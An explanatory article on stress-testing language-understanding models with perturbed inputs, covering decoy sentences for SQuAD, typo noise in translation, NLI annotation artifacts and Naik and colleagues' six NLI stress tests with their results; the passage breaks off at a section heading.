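# Stress-testing transformer models of language understanding with perturbed inputs

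## Background: the tasks, the models and what a perturbed input tests

A stress test for a language-understanding model is a set of test questions that researchers have altered, usually with a rule-based program, to see whether the model still answers correctly. The alteration may be as small as two swapped letters or as large as an extra sentence that looks like the answer but isn't. Since 2017, researchers have run such tests on several generations of models, from recurrent networks to the large language models behind current chatbots.

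### Two tasks

Natural language understanding is the part of language processing that extracts meaning from text. Nobody can tell directly from a model's internals whether it has understood a text, so researchers set tasks that should be hard for a system that has not. Two such tasks dominate the stress-testing literature.

In natural language inference (NLI), the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. *Contradiction* means that it must be false, and *neutral* covers the cases where the premise leaves the matter open. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argue that the task suits testing because it demands little besides a good representation of what sentences mean, whereas translation or dialogue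 brings in other hard problems as well. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 sentence pairs, among them these:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction |
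| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral |

The premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Four more people labelled each development and test pair, and the majority of the five votes became the official answer. All five votes matched on only 58.2% of the pairs. For the vegetarian pair, one of the four chose entailment.

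The other task is extractive question answering, in which the model gets a passage and a question and marks the span of words in the passage that answers the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage explains that precipitation is a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity", and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The right span is "gravity". To find it, a reader has to see that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions were told to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the passage.

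SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the share of the model's answers that are identical to one of the human answers. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's span is in the human answer) and recall (how much of the human answer is in the model's span). If the human answer is "monsoon trough" and the model marks "movement of the monsoon trough", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is zero. Every question in the first version has its answer somewhere in the passage, so a model never has to detect unanswerable questions. The second version added over 50,000 of them, according to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

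### Recurrent networks and transformers

When these datasets appeared, most of the strong systems were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates at each word from the previous state and the new word. The early stress tests commonly used the LSTM (long short-term memory network) or the BiLSTM, which makes one pass in each direction. The weakness of recurrent networks is that information from early words can be lost over many updates. The average MultiNLI premise has about 22 words, so information from the first word has to last through about twenty updates to affect the final state.

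The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built for machine translation, drops the running summary. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the text and revises all of them at once, layer after layer, through an operation called self-attention. From each position's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one position's query with the keys of all positions, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values as the new content for that position:

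$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of the whole text, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Any two words are now one step apart, wherever they are in the sentence. The operation itself does not use word order, so the network adds a position signal to each vector at the start. The drawback is that computation grows with the square of the text's length.

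An altered word can therefore influence every other position from the first layer on, and the intact words can help compensate for the change in the same way. The architecture alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

The other change was in training. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a transformer model of the same name that learns in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model processes 800 million words of unlabelled text from books and 2,500 million from Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network's parameters to predict the originals from the words on both sides. It also trains the network to tell whether the second of two sentences followed the first in the source text. In *fine-tuning*, researchers add a small output layer and continue training all the parameters on labelled examples of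 one task, which took at most an hour on Google's specialised hardware.

For NLI, the model takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a marker between them, and the output layer picks one of the three labels from the final vector of a special marker at the front. For SQuAD, the model takes the question and passage together, and the output layer scores each word of the passage as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer. On MultiNLI, BERT's larger version reached 86.7% accuracy on familiar genres, compared with 66.9% for the BiLSTM that Williams and colleagues trained in 2017.

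Most large language models are also transformers, but in these models each position attends only to the text before it, and they are trained to predict the next piece of text. Testers usually give them the task as written instructions instead of fine-tuning them.

### How text becomes tokens

For both kinds of BERT input, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens* from a fixed list, each with its own learned vector. Frequent words usually become one token and rare words several, which is why people speak of subword tokens.

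The best-known way to build the list is byte pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted from data compression. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new symbol, and repeats. Given the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it merges "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", and also "e" and a final "r". It can then split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er", a sensible analysis that requires no grammatical rules. BERT has a list of 30,000 tokens built by a related procedure.

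A typo can split a word that is normally a single token into several. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which becomes "youneg" with one stray letter and reaches the model as "you" and "neg". A person sees a familiar word with a typo, but the model receives two different tokens, with vectors it learned from other contexts. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), dropping one letter from "development" similarly breaks the single token into "de", "vel" and "oment".

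How much harm this does depends on the model and on the tokenizer. Tsuji and colleagues asked models for a word from its definition ("a young swan" should give "cygnet"), chose items that each model got right, and then put a typo into the most important token of the definition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and to 95% for one with 27 billion. Because the models had already got these items right, accuracy could only fall, so the figures are more useful for comparing sizes than for estimating the effect of typos in everyday use. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models with the same architecture, training corpus and starting values but different tokenizers. They found that one working on raw bytes, with no learned word pieces, withstood perturbations substantially better than the standard subword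 models, and they conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than the number of parameters. Tsuji and colleagues' result is compatible with that conclusion, because they compared sizes within a family that shares one tokenizer, but it suggests that size matters too.

### What a held-out score can hide

Researchers usually evaluate a model on these tasks by supervised testing, in which they score its answers against human labels on data kept out of training. MultiNLI has 20,000 pairs for development and 20,000 for the final test. Half of each set is *matched*, drawn from the five genres in the training data, and half is *mismatched*, drawn from five other genres.

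Testing on held-out data exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a regularity found throughout the dataset. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of such weaknesses, reproduces a count of the MultiNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Of these, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. A rule that labels every such pair an entailment is therefore right on 89% of them, whatever the sentences mean. The same rule would wrongly label "The nurse thanked the pilot" as entailing "The pilot thanked the nurse". A model that has learned this rule will score nearly the same on those pairs as a model that tracks who thanked whom, because the test set has few sentences that distinguish the two.

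Other cues appear in the hypothesis alone. The survey cites classifiers that received only the hypothesis and still did much better than guessing, which should be impossible if the label depends on how the two sentences relate.

The mismatched half of MultiNLI guards against this only in part. Its premises come from new genres, but crowdworkers from the same pool wrote the hypotheses under much the same instructions, so their habits of phrasing carry over. The strongest model in the original MultiNLI experiments scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched ones. These similar scores could equally mean that the model had learned something general about English or about how crowdworkers write hypotheses, and the average score does not show which.

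### Perturbations and stress tests

A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to an input by a stated rule. If the correct answer stays the same, the change is *label-preserving*. Misspelling "the" as "teh" normally preserves the label, as does adding a statement that is always true. A *label-changing* perturbation gives the input a different correct answer, which the tester must supply. For example, if the premise is "I love the Cinderella story" and the tester replaces "love" with its antonym to make the hypothesis "I hate the Cinderella story", the correct label is contradiction.

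A model fails on a label-preserving edit by changing a correct answer. On a label-changing edit, it typically fails by keeping its original answer. Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the resulting sentence, so a program applying a rule can get it wrong. For example, a random letter substitution can turn "now" into "not", and the original answer may then no longer be correct.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, took the term "stress test" from software engineering, where testers run a system beyond its normal operating capacity to find its weak points and confirm that it still meets its specification. They built six such tests for NLI, and a lot of later work reuses them. The analogy is loose, because a web server under stress gets more requests than usual, while a language model gets about the usual amount of text,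 but of a kind that its training data rarely contained. Some of that text, such as the Cinderella sentences, is ordinary English. Both kinds of stress test deliberately search for a breaking point, testing one suspected weakness at a time and holding everything else as steady as possible.

A stress test is scored against known correct answers, which come from the original dataset or from the rule used to build the test. Metamorphic testing, a related method, doesn't use correct answers and checks only that the outputs for an original input and its changed version are related as expected.

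### Absolute and relative drop

Most papers report the result as a fall in accuracy, and they calculate the fall in two ways. With $A_{o}$ for accuracy on the original inputs and $A_{p}$ for accuracy on the perturbed ones:

$$\text{absolute drop} = A_{o} - A_{p} \qquad\qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_{o} - A_{p}}{A_{o}}$$

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The absolute drop is 20 percentage points. The relative drop is 20/80, or 25%, which means the model gives a quarter fewer correct answers.

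Papers report drops in accuracy both in percentage points and as relative percentages, often using only a percent sign for either. Naik and colleagues write that accuracy on one of their tests fell by 23.4% on average. Their table of results shows that this is a drop in percentage points, equivalent to a relative drop of about 33%. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) ran that test on newer models. It gives relative drops in brackets beside each accuracy but refers to percentage points in its discussion. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 90.0% to 59.0%, a drop of 31.0 points, which appears in brackets as a relative drop of 34.4. This is nearly equal to the older models' average relative drop, and RoBERTa's 59.0% was higher than the accuracy of any older model. Comparing the 34.4 directly with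 the earlier 23.4 would wrongly suggest that RoBERTa did worse.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. A model that falls from 90% to 70% accuracy loses more points than one that falls from 60% to 45% (20 against 15), but a smaller share of its correct answers (22% against 25%). Neither measure accounts for guessing, which gets about 33% on a three-label task. A model that starts at 45% is no better than chance after losing only 12 points, so its small drop does not show that it is robust.

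## Decoy sentences, scrambled letters and dataset shortcuts, 2017 to 2018

Judging by held-out scores in 2017, computers would soon read as well as people. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang reported an F1 score on SQuAD of 84.7 for the best system and 91.2 for humans. In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft announced exact-match scores of 82.44 and 82.650 (Fortune, *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do*, 2018), slightly above the human score of 82.304.

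Hopes for NLI were at least as high. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes Yoav Goldberg, who wrote a year earlier that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

Goldberg was more sceptical about SQuAD. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quotes him as saying that the human score measured the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities. The crowdworkers who produced that score had about 24 seconds per question and earned six cents an answer. One answered "Edinburgh" when asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, while two answered "Scottish Parliament building", and this disagreement lowered the human score.

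These objections concern the human results in the comparison, but three papers that appeared between July 2017 and March 2018 cast doubt on the machine results.

### Decoy sentences

Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same. Their main method, AddSent, builds such a decoy in four steps:

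1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with the nearest word in a table of word vectors. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, using a list of 26 types. The real answer here is a proper noun, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
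3. One of about fifty handwritten rules combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent runs the model on every surviving version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks a surviving version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

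AddAny builds a decoy of ten words that need not be grammatical. It starts with random common words and revises them one position at a time. For each position, it tries twenty more common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 the most. This can take thousands of queries per question and requires access to the model's probabilities for all possible answers. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words.

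Jia and Liang tested all four methods on two recurrent architectures, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble (several copies whose predictions are combined).

| Method | Queries the model? | Grammatical? | Average F1 of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | – | – | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | No | Yes | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Yes, a few times | Yes | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Yes, up to thousands of times | No | 46.1 |
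| AddAny | Yes, up to thousands of times | No | 6.7 |

They then ran AddSent on twelve more published models they had not used to develop the method. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, a relative drop of about 52%, and no model stayed above 47. The model with the best original score, the ReasoNet ensemble, fell from 81.1 to 39.4.

People also did worse on AddSent, falling from 92.6 to 79.5, but AddSent reports the worst of up to five attempts, and a person who answers five times will probably slip once. AddOneSent is a fairer comparison because it does not select the worst attempt. On it, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost about 29 on average. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one decoy that a reader could take as a real answer.

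The pattern of errors suggests that the models were selecting the sentence most similar to the question. In 96.6% of their failures, the four main models chose an answer inside the decoy, whereas people did so in 27.3% of theirs. Models held up better when the passage repeated the question's wording. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Models also did better on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves the decoy with little in common with it. Jia and Liang call the fault *overstability*, meaning that the model treats two sentences as equivalent even though a changed word gives them different meanings.

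AddAny's 6.7 is the most dramatic figure in the table, but it is weaker evidence about reading in general. The BiDAF ensemble scored 2.7 on word strings found by searching against it, and 54.8 on those found by searching against the Match-LSTM ensemble. With AddSent, the corresponding scores were 34.2 and 38.7. AddSent's grammatical decoys therefore exposed a weakness that the models shared, while much of AddAny's effect was specific to the model under attack.

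To test whether training on decoys would help, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with an uncorrected decoy (steps 1 to 3) added to each training example. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the decoy to the start of the passage and changed the set of fake answers, for example using the name Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean in decoys about a person. The retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly better than the 34.3 of a model trained without decoys. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few familiar fake answers. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a later version, AddSent-Diverse, which varies the decoys to prevent this kind of learning.

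### Scrambled letters

A model can also have the opposite fault, *oversensitivity*, and change its output when the meaning of the input stays the same. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) looked for this fault in translation systems. They started from a popular internet text claiming that people can read words with scrambled letters as long as the first and last letters are in place. A German speaker who didn't know the text easily translated a scrambled German version, but one of the leading systems produced "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten".

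For the full experiment, they applied five kinds of noise to transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, which the systems had to translate into English. The scores below are for translations from French by charCNN, a system that computes each word's vector from its letters. They are BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

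| Noise | Rule | "noise" becomes | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | noise | 42.5 |
| Natural | Replace the word with a recorded human error, if there is one | noize (for instance) | 17.4 |
| Swap | Swap two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last alone | nosie | 10.5 |
| Middle random | Shuffle all letters except the first and last | nisoe | 9.7 |
| Fully random | Shuffle all letters | iones | 1.7 |
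| Keyboard | Replace one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard | noide | 8.3 |

Belinkov and Bisk collected errors from Wikipedia edit histories and from the writing of language learners. One German example is "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". They had no English errors, so "noize" for "noise" is only an illustration.

The table can't show whether a human misspelling is easier to translate than a random one, because the types of noise differ in how many words they change. Natural errors seem to do the least damage, but they changed only about 41% of the words in the French test set, since the lists had no error for the rest. Keyboard and fully random noise change every word they can, and swap and middle random noise change every word of four or more letters. The scores also don't predict performance on ordinary text, where most words have no error.

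One wrong letter can do more harm than two swapped ones, as in the French results. The effect was stronger in Nematus, which works on subword tokens. Its score for German fell from 34.2 to 3.4 under swap noise and to 0.6 under keyboard noise. Belinkov and Bisk point out that a keyboard error introduces a new letter into the word, which often breaks the patterns a system relies on.

A spell checker only partly solved the problem. On German text with natural errors, Google Translate's score dropped from 38.7 to 18.6, and running Google's own spell checker first raised it to 25.0. On Czech text, the spell checker lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2, because a misspelled word often had many possible corrections and the test always accepted the first.

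Training on noise worked much better, but mainly for the kind of noise in the training data. A French charCNN trained on fully random noise scored 39.7 on such text and also coped with the two milder forms of scrambling. It scored 3.1 on keyboard errors, worse than the model trained on clean text. No artificial noise helped much with human errors, where the best score was 18.7. Training on natural errors raised that score to 36.0, but the training and test errors came from the same lists, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with particular misspellings. A mixture of random, keyboard and natural noise gave the best average but lowered the score on clean text by five to six BLEU points.

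To see why artificial noise transferred so badly, Belinkov and Bisk examined about forty of the German errors. Around a third followed the sound of the word, as "Trozdem" does, and another third left out a letter. None of their four artificial rules was designed to produce either kind of error. But their conclusion was too pessimistic. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that adding only artificial noise to a transformer's training data significantly improved its translations of text with many natural misspellings, on the same benchmark. The 2017 experiments used recurrent models, and Aspillaga and colleagues later found that the same decoys and noise hurt the performance of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa less than that of recurrent models, though still considerably.

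### Dataset shortcuts

Decoys and typos show that a model fails on altered text, but they don't explain why it scored so well on the original. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found part of the explanation in the data. They trained a classifier to predict the usual three labels from the hypothesis alone and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the most common label.

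The classifier was fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text using only its words and pairs of adjacent words. They tried it on MultiNLI and on its predecessor SNLI, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs with photo captions as premises.

| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

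Gururangan and colleagues attribute these scores to *annotation artifacts*, patterns that crowdworkers leave in a dataset when they write many examples quickly. To find them, they measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

The value is zero if a word is as common under one label as its overall frequency predicts, and positive if it is more common. They added 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate the list.

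Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general or approximate words, such as "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "some" and "at least". Neutral ones added a detail that the premise leaves open, with words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions contained "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also contained "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs.

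Some of these habits may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailment "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest entailment cues in the dataset. Length was another cue. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

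To test whether ordinary NLI models use this shortcut, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into *Easy* pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and *Hard* pairs, which it got wrong. They then tested three strong models trained on full pairs. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the Easy pairs and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the Easy pairs and 64.1% on the Hard ones.

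The gap is good evidence that the models use the cues. It probably exaggerates how much worse they would do without any, because a pair counts as Hard when the classifier got it wrong, and in many such pairs the cues will point to the wrong label. Still, 64.1% is well above the 35% from always choosing the most common label, so DIIN must have been using the premise as well.

Poliak and colleagues independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and on six their hypothesis-only model clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. The biggest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. They counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in contradictions. But a high score without the premise isn't always due to an artifact. One of the other datasets asks whether someone or something in a sentence was sentient, and anyone can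 guess that experts were sentient and a campaign was not. A model that answers such questions correctly has learned something true about the world, even if it has not inferred anything from the premise.

Repairing a dataset afterwards is difficult. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would turn the word into a cue for the other two labels. Deleting all the Easy pairs would also remove examples that teach valid facts, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing the cues across labels, or changing how crowdworkers write the examples. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried the second approach with several new writing procedures. Hypothesis-only models scored lower on the resulting data, but possibly just because the examples were worse. As Schlegel and colleagues point out, a dataset can also contain cues even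 if a hypothesis-only model scores poorly on it.

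## Six stress tests for natural language inference, 2018

The hypothesis-only experiments showed that NLI models relied on shortcuts, but not which sentence pairs they got wrong as a result. Naik and colleagues read a sample of the pairs that one strong model had misclassified, sorted them by probable cause, and wrote programs that produced thousands of new pairs for each of six causes.

### From errors to tests

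Nie and Bansal's model was the best single system in RepEval 2017, a competition on MultiNLI. It was a *sentence encoder*, meaning it turned the premise and the hypothesis into one vector each and compared only those vectors. Naik and colleagues sampled 100 misclassified pairs from both the matched and the mismatched development sets.

| Probable cause | Matched | Mismatched | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
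| Word overlap | 29% | 28% | Many shared words lead to "entailment", very few to "neutral" |
| Negation | 13% | 12% | "No" or "not" leads to "contradiction" |
| Real-world knowledge | 12% | 14% | The pair depends on a fact that neither sentence gives |
| Ambiguity | 6% | 8% | The right label is unclear even to people |
| Antonymy | 5% | 4% | The model misses a contradiction between opposites |
| Numerical reasoning | 4% | 4% | The model ignores a difference in numbers |
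| Length mismatch | 3% | 6% | Extra material in a long premise distracts the model |
| Grammaticality | 3% | 4% | A sentence has a spelling or agreement error |
| Unknown | 26% | 20% | No visible cause |

The shares are rough. The smaller categories contain only a handful of pairs, and the cause of an error is a reader's judgement.

Naik and colleagues did not build tests for three of the error categories. Items on real-world knowledge would have needed human writers, nobody can reasonably expect a model to solve ambiguous pairs, and the unknown errors had nothing in common to test. For grammaticality, they tested only misspellings. The six remaining categories cover a little under 60% of the sampled errors.

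Jia and Liang's decoy sentences don't carry over to NLI. A SQuAD answer stays correct when someone adds a sentence about a different TV network to the passage, but an NLI label describes how two whole texts relate, so any new information in either text can change it. For example, if a premise entails "The country's history has been turbulent" and a tester adds "and its neighbours have lived in peace" to that hypothesis, the premise no longer supports all of it, and the correct label becomes neutral. Adding the same words to the premise instead could make it entail or contradict a hypothesis that had been neutral.

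Naik and colleagues avoided this problem differently in each of three classes of test. *Competence tests*, on antonyms and numbers, use new sentence pairs whose labels follow from the rule that produced them. *Distraction tests*, on word overlap, negation and length mismatch, add only words that carry no information. The *noise test* misspells a word. The project page describes all six tests as sanity checks and recommends using them alongside the ordinary MultiNLI evaluation.

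### Building the competence tests

For the antonymy test, a program processed each premise and hypothesis in the development set separately. It chose a sense for each noun and adjective using the Lesk algorithm, which picks the dictionary sense whose definition shares the most words with the surrounding text. It then replaced the word with an antonym for that sense from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. The original and altered sentences became a new pair labeled contradiction. This produced 1,561 matched and 1,734 mismatched pairs.

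Three annotators checked 100 of the pairs. For 86% of these, at least two agreed that the pair was a contradiction, and for 87%, at least two found the sentences grammatical.

Errors in the rest are easy to find in *stress tests nli*, a copy of the released sets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. In a sentence praising a woman for "a fabulous face and figure to match", the program took "figure" in the sense of figure and ground and produced "a fabulous face and ground to match". It also changed the interior of a palace from "very dark" to "very day". Some swaps produced good English but no contradiction. For example, advice to visit a place at sundown is compatible with advice to visit it at sunrise. The pairs also overlap heavily. A single sentence about "product reliability" supplied four of them, using "unreliability", "undependability" and two clumsier synonyms,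 so the set contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests.

Numbers needed a different source, because few MultiNLI pairs involve quantities. Naik and colleagues turned to AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems with worked solutions. They dropped problems without a numerical answer and problems whose solution ran to more than three sentences, split the rest into sentences, and kept the 40,000 or so that contained a number. They then required a named person, place or organisation, since sentences without one tend to be about abstractions, such as the smallest five-digit number with certain divisors. That left 2,500 premises, and the program wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. The rules are easiest to see on a shortened version of one of them:

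| Label | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Change a number and add "less than" or "more than" so that the result is true | Tim has 350 pounds of cement | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement |
| Contradiction | Either change a number or put "less than" or "more than" before the original one | Tim has 350 pounds of cement | Tim has 750 pounds of cement |
| Neutral | Swap the two sentences of the entailed pair | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement | Tim has 350 pounds of cement |

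The result was 7,596 pairs. Three annotators checked a sample of 100, and at least two of them agreed with the program's label on 91% of the pairs, judged 92% grammatical, and considered 98% trivial for a person. Because the pairs don't require solving the original algebra problem, *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019), a later collection of tests on quantities, reused them as a "synthetic sanity check".

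### Adding a tautology

The distraction tests rely on a small piece of logic. A *tautology* is a statement that is true in every possible situation. If $T$ is a tautology and $p$ any statement, then "$p$ and $T$" is true in exactly the situations in which $p$ is true:

$$p \wedge T \equiv p$$

Each of the three NLI labels depends only on the situations in which the premise $p$ and the hypothesis $h$ are true. Replacing $p$ with $p \wedge T$, or $h$ with $h \wedge T$, therefore does not change the label, so a tester can add the tautology $T$ to any pair in the dataset without relabeling it.

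The program applied this to all of the roughly 20,000 pairs in the MultiNLI development set. The table shows the changes on a slightly reworded pair from Naik and colleagues' paper.

| Test | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Perhaps no other country has had so turbulent a history. | The country's history has been turbulent. |
| Word overlap | Unchanged | Adds "and true is true" |
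| Negation | Unchanged | Adds "and false is not true" |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times | Unchanged |

Naik and colleagues score a model with this formula:

$$\text{Adv}(a)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{test}}}\mathbb{1}\{f(p_i,h_i,a)=c_i\}$$

Here $a$ is the added tautology, $f$ gives the model's label for pair $i$ with the tautology added, and $c_i$ is the pair's original correct label. The bracketed term is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The formula calculates ordinary accuracy on the altered pairs, using the original labels as the correct answers.

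The logic applies to complete statements, but the program adds words to the end of any text. In "Jon said he would try a new approach and true is true", the tautology can be read as part of what Jon said, and a premise about Jon's plans doesn't guarantee that he said the tautology. MultiNLI also contains fragments of telephone conversation that are not statements.

A more obvious objection is that people don't normally add phrases like "and true is true" to what they say. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people expect one another's remarks to be informative and relevant, so a listener may look for a hidden point in such a phrase. Naik and colleagues raised the problem themselves and asked three annotators to label pairs from the distraction sets. Their labels agreed with the official ones on 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length-mismatch pairs, close to the agreement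 that Williams and colleagues had found on unaltered MultiNLI. Naik and colleagues conclude that the pairs are not too unnatural or difficult. Only two of another 100 altered pairs were ungrammatical, neither because of the added words.

The reply deals with difficulty better than with naturalness, because the check shows only that people label the sentences correctly, which they can do even when they find a sentence bizarre. But that is enough for how Naik and colleagues use the tests. If people outperform a model by 30 points on the same odd sentences, the model has a problem that oddness alone doesn't explain. Naik and colleagues give no agreement figure for the negation set, whose tautology is the hardest of the three to process.

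### Misspelling one word

The noise test follows Belinkov and Bisk's work on translation but adds much less noise. The program changes only one word, chosen at random from the hypothesis. It either swaps two neighbouring letters ("teh" for "the") or replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("contractimg" for "contracting"). In pietrolesci's Hugging Face version, *stress_tests_nli*, the spelling set has about 9,140 pairs, compared with about 9,830 for negation.

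For each kind of typo, Naik and colleagues also made separate sets with misspelled content words (nouns and adjectives) and misspelled function words such as articles and pronouns. The kind of word made little difference to the scores. The scores in their main table are identical to those for content words, so the main set may contain only misspelled nouns and adjectives. That would also explain its smaller size, since some short hypotheses have neither.

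### What six models scored

Naik and colleagues ran the tests on six sentence encoders. One was Nie and Bansal's model. Another was an ensemble by Chen and colleagues, which won RepEval overall and builds part of each word's vector from its letters. RiverCorners and InferSent each have a single BiLSTM layer. RiverCorners averages the hidden states of all words to get the sentence vector (*mean pooling*), while InferSent keeps the largest value in each dimension (*max pooling*). The two baselines were a plain BiLSTM, also with mean pooling, and CBOW, which adds up the word vectors and so ignores word order.

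The table gives accuracy in per cent on the matched pairs. The numerical test has only one version.

| Model | Original | Antonymy | Numerical | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
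| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| CBOW | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| Average | 70.5 | 16.2 | 28.7 | 53.3 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 61.6 |

Every model lost accuracy on every test. The mismatched scores are within two points of these, except on antonymy, where they differ by up to four.

The ranking also changed. Nie and Bansal's model was the best on the original pairs and the worst on four of the six tests, while the plain BiLSTM came second on two of the three distraction tests. Naik and colleagues had chosen the six weaknesses by reading the errors of Nie and Bansal's model, so the tests targeted its faults. The results therefore don't show that the simpler model is more robust in general. An analysis of InferSent's errors might have led to different tests, with a different model in last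 place.

### Antonyms and the missing control

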